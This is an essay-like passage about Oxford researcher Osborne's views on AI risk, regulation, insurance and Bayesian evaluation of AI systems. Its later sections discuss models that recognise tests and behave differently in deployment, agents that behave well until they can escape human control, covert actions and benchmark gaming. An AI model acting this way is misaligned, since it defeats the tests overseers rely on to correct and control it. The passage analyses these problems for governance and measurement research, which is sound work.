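Her most definite forecast was about work that requires a deep understanding of people, such as leadership, mentoring, negotiation and persuasion. She was confident that AI was unlikely to compete with humans in this work for at least five years, that is, until January 2028.

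The claim at the hearing that AI was "unlikely to be a competitor" at persuasion was wrong. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than two months after the hearing. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where the two sides weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. These were short debates between strangers, which differ from an MP trying to win over a colleague of ten years.

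The debates did not test the parts of her forecast about leadership, mentoring or negotiation. Leadership is especially hard to check because it has no equivalent of a ten-minute debate with a measurable winner.

Clark asked whether machines would soon outdo "the most eminent physician" at diagnosis. Osborne said she didn't think we should use AI for diagnosis immediately. In support, she said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had predicted in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years. She preferred to see AI take over paperwork in the National Health Service.

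Researchers in Sweden were already testing one diagnostic use of AI. Their trial had finished enrolling about 106,000 women for breast screening by the end of 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

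Waiting for such a trial was reasonable in 2023. Now that the trial has reported its results, her advice no longer holds for breast screening. The trial does support her view that AI works best as an aid to professionals, since radiologists still read the scans.

Microsoft published a study in Science in October 2026, and described it that month in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The study is harder to fit with that view, because the AI worked alone. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft reported that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reported 80% for the system and 47% for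 the physicians. The physicians were not specialists in the diseases concerned, so the study doesn't quite answer Clark's question about the most eminent ones, and neither the system nor the physicians examined real patients.

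## Talks and interviews on tech companies and regulation, 2023 to 2025

At the hearing, Osborne mostly talked about what AI might become able to do. In later interviews, she spent more time on who controls it. In Computer Weekly's 2023 *AI interview*, she said the private sector had become too powerful in AI and that states should step in.

### AI and the corporation

Osborne compared an AI with a corporation, which she described as a way of processing information and making decisions. A corporation overcomes the limit on what one person can take in by bringing many people together, with structures that pass information between them, and she said an AI can grow in a similar way. A big company can also combine what it knows about the whole world with what it knows about one town, which a small local rival will struggle to match. AI makes big companies even better at this, so Osborne saw it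 as extending the power they already have.

Osborne also called corporations "quite ruthless", because they usually pursue a narrow goal, such as shareholder value, at the expense of other things people want. She said anyone thinking about existential risk should consider how far corporations have already reshaped the world, and not always for the public good.

Osborne used Volkswagen as her example. In 2015, US authorities found that the company had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during the test. If people working together can do this, she asked, how much more harm might come from an AI whose abilities matched or exceeded theirs?

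The scandal is a good illustration of the worry that an AI system will behave well under test and differently afterwards. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The scandal is a weaker illustration of Osborne's claim that harm needs no malice, since people at Volkswagen knew they were cheating. But they presumably didn't want to damage anyone's lungs. They wanted to sell diesel cars, and the pollution didn't count against that goal.

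Osborne thought an AI could do great harm if its goals were "even slightly misaligned" with human ones, because it could manipulate the worldwide networks that people now use to share information and make decisions. She imagined an AI in virus research that causes a pandemic just by pursuing the task people gave it.

The comparison doesn't depend on a machine seizing control of its reward, so it avoids most of the six assumptions behind the 2022 argument, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. Corporations have done a lot of damage over the centuries without coming close to ending the human species, partly because they need people. Employees can refuse an order or talk to the press, courts can send managers to prison, and companies need living customers for revenue. To argue from the Volkswagen example that AI could cause extinction, Osborne still has to argue that an AI could escape limits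 like these, and for that she needs something like the 2022 paper.

### Her list of harms

In the University of Oxford's profile of her, Osborne first says that biased decisions could shut out people who are already at a disadvantage. She mentions the Dutch tax authorities, who used algorithms to prosecute people claiming benefits. She is less worried about mass unemployment than about workers getting poorer, as taxi drivers did when Uber arrived and their income fell by about 10%. In the Industrial Revolution, she says, the average worker waited 60 years for a rise, though economic historians still argue about how long the wait was. Work was also among the main subjects of her Jimmy's Jobs podcast episode, *Working in AI for two decades, University of Oxford professor, Michael Osborne*, along with media fear-mongering and the opportunities AI offers.

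Osborne also worries that criminals could copy a person's voice from social media, then phone the person's parents and ask for emergency money. She sees a risk of conflict over Taiwan, which makes the chips used in most AI development. The loss of control she describes in the profile is closer to the corporation comparison than to Cohen's agent and camera. In her account, companies play a growing part in society, AI systems take over more of society's decisions, and people lose rights and dignity.

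The last item on the list is extinction. Osborne is concerned that AI could worsen existing dangers, including biological ones, and she notes that some people have proposed building AI into nuclear command and control. She warns against taking much comfort from having survived 60 years with nuclear weapons. Her warning is supported by the fact that even if the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were 1% every year, humanity would have about a 55% chance of getting through 60 years. By Bayes' rule, surviving that long less than doubles the odds that the yearly risk is zero rather than 1%.

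Scam phone calls and human extinction require different laws, but Osborne connects many of AI's harms by asking who controls the technology. She says that if she had funding to direct, she would first use it to make sure that democratic societies govern AI, not only a few large, opaque firms.

### What she wanted governments to do

Osborne told Computer Weekly that tech companies had got so far ahead because they had spent about ten years hiring university researchers "wholesale", while AI had come to require very large datasets, a lot of computing power and highly skilled engineers. Hardly anyone outside the tech sector, Osborne said, had all three.

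Several of her remedies would reduce that lead. Public computing power would let universities do research they can't afford. Data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it describes, would stop companies from controlling information about the public just because they had collected it. Narrower patents would let more people use existing techniques. She also wanted rules on what the companies do, including technical standards to make systems more transparent and reliable, and bans on the most harmful uses.

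For the bans, she pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. The Act became law in 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. They cover social scoring, among other things, and restrict police use of live facial recognition in public, which is close to what she had suggested to MPs.

The two groups of remedies are in tension. Osborne had told the MPs to try to gain time, but cheaper computing and weaker patents would help more organisations to build powerful AI, and each could join the race. The tension is small if public laboratories mostly study AI and don't try to build the most powerful systems. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 specialised chips, while the largest companies use hundreds of thousands. A university with access to Isambard-AI can do useful safety research but can't compete with OpenAI.

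Osborne thought AI essential for meeting many of the century's challenges and didn't want to stop it altogether. She defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, as people protesting against a real threat to their livelihoods. She said that people develop technology in response to political incentives, so they can use politics to get a different technology.

### The open letters of 2023

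Osborne signed two open letters in 2023. Cherwell's *Oxford professors join Musk and Wozniak in call for six month pause* (2023) names her as a signatory of the first, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to make the pause verifiable. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter cites the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne among research on AI's risks to humanity. Osborne spoke to Cherwell about nearer dangers, including targeted propaganda, misinformation and crime.

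No leading laboratory paused. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter exaggerated AI's capabilities and existential risk, and would probably lead companies to lock down their models even more. His objection is especially awkward for Osborne because locked-down models would strengthen the private control she wants to loosen. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute agreed with many of the letter's concerns but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

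The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Osborne signed it, as did Robert Trager and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. She explained her concern in Modern Diplomacy's *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority* (2023), describing AI as a possible competing organism, "a sort of invasive species that we've designed".

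The University of Oxford's profile describes the letters she signed as protests against the unregulated pace set by firms such as Microsoft and Google. That description fits the first letter but not the second, which Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed and which commits nobody to any particular action. The second letter's signatories lend some support to Osborne's complaint about recruitment. Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, who had been on the Oxford podcast panel with her in 2018, signed as employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

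### The disagreement at Oxford in October 2023

On 26 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI. The University of Oxford published its experts' reactions in *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). In a one-sentence response, Osborne welcomed the governance of AI by democracies, saying that at present only "a small number of opaque tech firms" really governed it. Three of her colleagues, for different reasons, wanted less attention on long-term risk.

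Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, called existential fears "misplaced". He said that AI was several key stages of development away from getting out of control, and that nobody had a credible account of how it could become sentient. He thought the present danger was that AI systems decide who gets access to services such as finance and education, so they should have to comply with rules before launch. Osborne's position doesn't depend on sentience, since a corporation pursues its goals without feeling anything. Holweg's point about distance was stronger in 2023, but a risk several stages away can still justify preparing early if laws take years to write. A check before launch could also come too late if a system causes harm inside the company during training or testing.

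Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, objected that extrapolation is often no better than guessing, and doubted that much could be gained from thinking about long-term risks without data. He wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of self-driving taxis in San Francisco, and regulation, if necessary, to make the companies share their data. Lessons about short-term risks might then help with longer-term ones.

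This is probably the hardest of the three objections for Osborne, because the 2022 argument was a chain of reasoning about machines that didn't exist. A Bayesian can reply that a lack of data justifies uncertainty, not an assumption that the risk is low. Researchers have also begun to collect the missing data. The July 2026 experiment on OpenAI's o3 measured how far a model sides with its grader. It tested only part of the argument, but it weakens Tarassenko's complaint that there are no supporting data. Osborne could easily accept Tarassenko's wish to make companies share what they know.

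Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, disagreed with Sunak more than with Osborne. He argued that lawmakers can write sensible laws for a technology before they understand it, citing the 1995 European data protection directive, which set rules for automated processing long before modern AI. He also argued that governments should start from society's values and not let companies determine what can be regulated. He was relieved that the government's reports for the summit focused more on known risks than on "far-fetched long-term risks".

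Osborne and Mittelstadt both want governments to have authority over tech companies. They disagree on whether that authority should also cover dangers that haven't appeared yet, and this affects which laws to write. A rule against discrimination applies when a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, but a rule against losing control of a model would have to apply much earlier, during training.

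Holweg also raised a difficulty for Osborne's appeal to democracies. He said that companies prefer to follow one global standard and look to the EU to set it, so Britain's decisions would be irrelevant to most of them. If he is right, British voters have little influence over AI unless their government can persuade others.

### The AI Governance Initiative and compulsory insurance

The AI Governance Initiative aims partly to influence other governments. According to its launch announcement, the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), its task was to anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation. Osborne contributes expertise in machine learning, and Trager is a social scientist who specialises in international relations. They also train graduates for careers in government, industry and civil society.

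In October 2024 Oxford Talks listed both of them as speakers at a meeting for researchers on the technical side of AI governance. The meeting's questions appear in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Past Events*. One, which comes directly from the 2022 argument, was whether people can keep control of systems that bypass oversight to maximise long-term reward. Another, which repeats the Volkswagen problem, was whether safety tests are reliable if AI behaves differently during them.

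The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits the Initiative with shaping debates at the United Nations and in the EU, Britain and the United States. It cites affiliates in senior posts at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and an official meeting in India before the 2026 AI summit. These examples suggest that the Initiative has access to policymakers, but don't establish that it changed any particular rule. According to the Oxford Martin School, its researchers have also warned MPs that Britain can't rely on continued access to the world's most advanced AI, a concern that fits with Osborne's call for public computing power.

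The Initiative has also worked on insurance, which became Osborne's most developed proposal for changing what companies do. In Mind Foundry's *Insuring Against AI Risk*, she compares AI developers with drivers, who must by law carry insurance so that accident victims get compensation. Under a similar law, developers who neglected safety would pay higher premiums. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report on US law that Osborne co-wrote, recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI. It also recommends strict liability for some harms, which means that a company has to pay for the damage even if nobody can prove it was careless.

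Suppose that a company worth £50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has reason to care about only £50 million of that. If such a law made it buy £200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be £200 million a year. The company would also still stand to lose its own £50 billion, so the risk would cost it £250 million a year, and it would have five times as much reason to reduce it. Neither the company nor its insurer would pay for the remaining £750 billion of damage. In a talk on the report, Osborne also listed punitive damages for near misses, which could make a company pay for a disaster that it narrowly avoided. Such damages matter most for the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim afterwards.

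Osborne also said in the talk that insurers face a problem because many of their customers depend on the same few AI suppliers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a £1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays out roughly £10 million every year. If all the customers use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in a bad one. The average annual payout is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

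*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" because they exclude AI from their policies and don't set standards for covering it. Generative AI fails three of the nine criteria the industry uses to decide whether it can insure something. If a government made cover compulsory while insurers refused to sell it, the law would work as a ban. Some signatories of the pause letter might welcome that, but Osborne presents insurance as a way to help smaller firms adopt AI. She has a stake in the idea, because Mind Foundry works on it with the Aioi R&D Lab, an insurance research group that she advises.

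### Regulation up to December 2026

In the Mind Foundry interview, Osborne called AI regulation "fragmentary and incomplete", even though she considered 2024 the year of AI regulation. Her description is still accurate at the end of 2026.

Britain has no AI act. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that he wants international principles to come before a British bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. In 2024 MPs had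 doubted that a global regime was realistic or desirable, so the government has moved towards Osborne's view on international rules. It has done less about the binding domestic rules she requested.

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026; "super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to audit against. Outside audits were among the requests in the 2023 pause letter. But the companies choose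 whether to take part, which leaves them much of the control that Osborne wants democracies to have.

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that neither government included that agreement in a written statement after the talks. Osborne had told MPs in 2023 that countries might control AI as they control nuclear weapons if they came to see it as comparably dangerous. The two presidents now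 use some arms control language but have published no limits that an inspector could check.

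## The 2026 case for measuring AI systems better

Enforcing a limit on AI requires measuring whether a system has crossed it, and Osborne argued in 2026 that nobody can yet do this well. In *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026), Osborne and Fazl Barez, technical director of the AI Governance Initiative, addressed the then-topical question of whether AI was slipping out of human control. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, they answer that existing instruments can't settle the question, but that better ones offer a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it.

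The article appeared on 21 September, during a bad month for AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described a recent wave of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra shares Osborne's diagnosis, and wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

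Osborne gives a fuller version of her argument in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, *Maike Osborne*. She writes that the ability to measure AI systems is falling behind the ability to build them. Capable observers disagree about what current models can do and how to govern them, and evidence rarely settles these disagreements because it is "thin and poorly calibrated". People base important decisions on a single score from a fixed set of questions, without knowing how uncertain the score is or when it stops being true.

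This partly answers Lionel Tarassenko's complaint in 2023 that people were speculating about long-term risk without data. But better data would settle only some of the disputes, because two people who agree that a risk is 1% can still disagree about whether to take it.

Osborne founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to study how much anyone can know about an AI system and how to act well under the remaining uncertainty. Her statement is a research agenda with no results, but other groups have already built versions of several of its parts.

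### A running estimate

Osborne wants evaluators to revise their estimate of a system's abilities after each result. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a simple version of this approach, which predicts how often a system will succeed on a benchmark. The starting estimate, *m*, comes from public results and counts for as much as two test results. After *n* attempts with *s* successes, the new estimate is (2*m* + *s*)/(2 + *n*).

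Suppose public results suggest a success rate of 60%, and the system then succeeds once in five attempts. Its raw score is 20%, but the formula gives 2.2/7, or about 31%, because five attempts are weak evidence. If it had succeeded 20 times in 100 attempts, the estimate would be 21%, and the 60% starting point would hardly matter. The standard deviation, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, would be 4 percentage points instead of 16.

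The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has a more elaborate Bayesian framework for evaluations whose results come in groups, such as several attempts at each of many tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues describe it in *HiBayES*. Most evaluators do much less, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty at all as part of the status quo in AI evaluation.

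### Choosing the next test

Nobody can test a modern AI system on every input, so Osborne treats evaluation as a problem of experimental design, in which evaluators choose what to measure next based on what they already believe and the resources each measurement requires.

Suppose a benchmark has two equally large groups of tasks, and a model succeeds on 99% of one group and 50% of the other. An evaluator would learn little from more tests of the first group. A standard rule, called Neyman allocation, is to test each group in proportion to its size and to how much its results vary. With 120 tests, an evaluator following this rule would run about 20 on the easy group and 100 on the hard one. An evaluator who divided the tests equally would need about 174 to estimate the overall success rate with the same precision.

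But the evaluator doesn't know in advance which results will vary. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a second model, which can be smaller than the one under test, to help choose the questions. They evaluated large models more effectively with less data than standard practice requires. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks in which a model generates its answer, and comes close to the best possible allocation. *BayesAME* (2026), another method for choosing tests, cites an older paper that Osborne co-wrote, "Bayesian quadrature for ratios".

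These methods mostly help to estimate an average precisely, but a catastrophe might come from a failure so rare that it never appears in even a well-chosen sample. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore includes work on estimating the likelihood of dangerous behaviours that are too rare to observe directly.

### Noticing a sudden change

Osborne's algorithms have helped self-driving cars detect when roadworks may have made their maps wrong, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Maike Osborne*. She wants to apply the same kind of method, changepoint detection, to AI progress. Her main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Capabilities could then grow too fast for people to oversee. She asks whether anyone could tell that recursive self-improvement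 had begun, how soon, and with what confidence.

Here is how a detector might work, with invented numbers. A capability score normally rises by 1 point a month, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the rate has just jumped to 3 points a month. The score then rises by 3 points every month. A 3-point rise is about 7.4 times as likely if the rate has jumped, so the evaluator's probability of a jump goes from 1% to 7% after the first month, then to 36%, 80% and 97% over the next three. The evaluator needs about four months to be fairly sure. An evaluator who was more suspicious at the start would notice sooner but raise more false alarms.

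An outsider can run such a detector only if the developer shares its scores promptly. If the developer publishes them ten months late, even a perfect algorithm will raise the alarm at least ten months late.

The score also has to measure the right thing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research or whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

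### Safety claims and if-then commitments

Osborne thinks a useful safety claim should be calibrated, meaning that claims made with 95% confidence turn out true about 95% of the time. Other people should be able to audit it. It should also state its assumptions and when it expires, because it becomes less reliable as the developer updates the AI system.

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests of a model and sees no failures. The evaluator starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of 300 clean tests is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. Bayesian inference then gives a probability of (1 − *x*)³⁰¹ that the true rate is above any level *x*. That probability is 5% when *x* is 0.99%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

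The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a model that people use a million times a day could fail almost 10,000 times a day without contradicting it. The claim also depends on the tests being independent. If the evaluator ran 30 tasks ten times each, and repeated attempts at a task always came out the same way, the evaluator would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 9%.

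The result also depends on the choice of prior. A company that began with a prior equivalent to 1,000 clean tests could announce an upper bound of 0.3% before testing anything. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* lists the difficulty of choosing priors among the drawbacks of Bayesian methods. If claims were auditable, as Osborne demands, outsiders could at least criticise a convenient prior.

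Many companies' safety policies now depend on claims of this kind because they contain if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specified safety measure if a model is found to have a specified capability. Osborne writes that such a commitment is "only as sound as the monitoring" that determines whether the condition has been met.

A developer might promise stronger security once a model can carry out a certain cyberattack in more than half of its attempts. If the model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, its 40% score is below the trigger, so the developer does nothing. But starting from a uniform prior, there is still a 19% chance that the true rate is above half. If the developer had instead promised to act whenever that chance exceeds 5%, it would have to either run more tests or strengthen security. This would penalize developers for testing too little, which the current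 form of promise rewards.

A developer also has to justify treating the score as a measure of the danger. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) argues for measurement models, which relate something unobservable to things people can observe. Without one, an evaluator could measure performance on a cyberattack exercise precisely and still know little about attacks on real companies.

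### Models that recognise a test

The 1% bound also depends on the model behaving the same way in use as it did under test. If it doesn't, the 300 clean results don't support that bound in deployment.

An evaluator who knew how often the model recognises a test could partly correct the bound. Suppose the model never fails when it recognises a test, and behaves normally when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, a failure rate below 1% in testing could mean a rate of up to about 10% in use. If it recognises 99% of them, the rate in use could be almost 100%. Osborne asks in the statement whether evaluators can work out behaviour in deployment from test data "even in principle". In this example they can, but only with information that the test results don't contain.

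*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that evaluators can't verify a model's alignment from its behaviour alone. It calls a model evaluation-aware if its actions depend on any signal correlated with being tested, such as a regularity in how evaluators write prompts. With evaluation awareness, models that behave identically throughout a finite set of tests can behave differently elsewhere, so the tests can't distinguish them.

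*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That alone doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments suggesting that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently. But it also cites evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they reason explicitly about being tested, and can take more when researchers remove that reasoning.

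The error can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the AI Security Institute took tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran them in its test environment. Comparing these runs with the original sessions helps separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployments of GPT-5.2 with traditional handcrafted tests. On three measures, evaluation awareness in the simulations was within 2.6 times the rate in actual use, much closer than in the traditional tests.

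Both projects rely partly on models mentioning in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A fall in such mentions could mean that models notice fewer tests, or just that they write down less of their reasoning.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that stricter tests can reduce the problem but never remove it, because models can adapt to a test even if no one designs them to. They want oversight bodies that can detect when their own instruments are losing accuracy and then reform themselves. Osborne could accept this by putting expiry dates on the tests as well as on the claims.

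### Agents that nobody can test safely

Michael Cohen, Osborne's co-author on the 2022 reward paper, has made a more radical objection. In "Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in Science in 2024, he and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that nobody can usefully test the safety of highly capable agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Giving such an agent a real opportunity to escape human control during a test is dangerous, but an agent without one may recognise this and behave well until it has one. They proposed to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type, and to control the resources needed to make them.

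Osborne did not co-write the article, but her position can accommodate much of its argument. If tests can't show how some class of agent will behave in deployment, then by her own standard nobody can make a sound safety claim about that class. Her Bayesian approach also considers how bad a failure would be. After 300 clean tests, the expected failure rate in the earlier illustration is about 0.3%. This might be acceptable for a system that books restaurants, but not for one whose first failure could be permanent. Combined with the precautionary principle she recommended to MPs in 2023, this reasoning would support a ban.

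The proposal by Cohen and his co-authors also depends on measurement, because a regulator has to decide which agents are capable enough to prohibit. Computing power is easier to measure than intentions, but a limit based on it can go out of date as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

Her programme can't supply a rule for the period before the measurements are good enough. A developer has to build an agent before anyone can test the finished version, and by then the danger that Cohen describes may already exist. Forecasts from weaker models could give some warning, but they depend on the assumption that the stronger model will resemble the weaker ones, which Cohen rejected with his comparison of the dog and the bear.

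### What the public can demand

Brent Mittelstadt, who in 2023 wanted governments to concentrate on known risks, returned to the subject with his Oxford colleague Sandra Wachter in *AI's existential crisis* (2026). They note that AI companies themselves warn that what they build could be an existential danger. They argue that the public, which pays for AI and sustains it, should demand more than a promise of growth. This raises a difficulty for Osborne, because people could have excellent estimates of a risk and still have no say in whether a company takes it.

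Osborne's programme can make the public's demands more specific. A government could require a company to publish its failure estimates with their priors and expiry dates, and could suspend a model when its safety claim expires. Insurers could use the same estimates to set premiums for the compulsory insurance she has proposed. In this way, better measurement might rein in companies as well as their models.

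Somebody has to make companies hand over the data, and somebody outside the company probably has to check it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from the AI Governance Initiative, identifies a conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, and considers tests developed by governments, contractors and independent organisations. Key companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but access doesn't guarantee good evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

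Statistics also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable or who should profit from it. Those are political decisions, and a company that dislikes the likely answer could use the shortage of good measurements as an excuse to postpone them. Mittelstadt's 2023 example of the European data protection directive is a useful reply.
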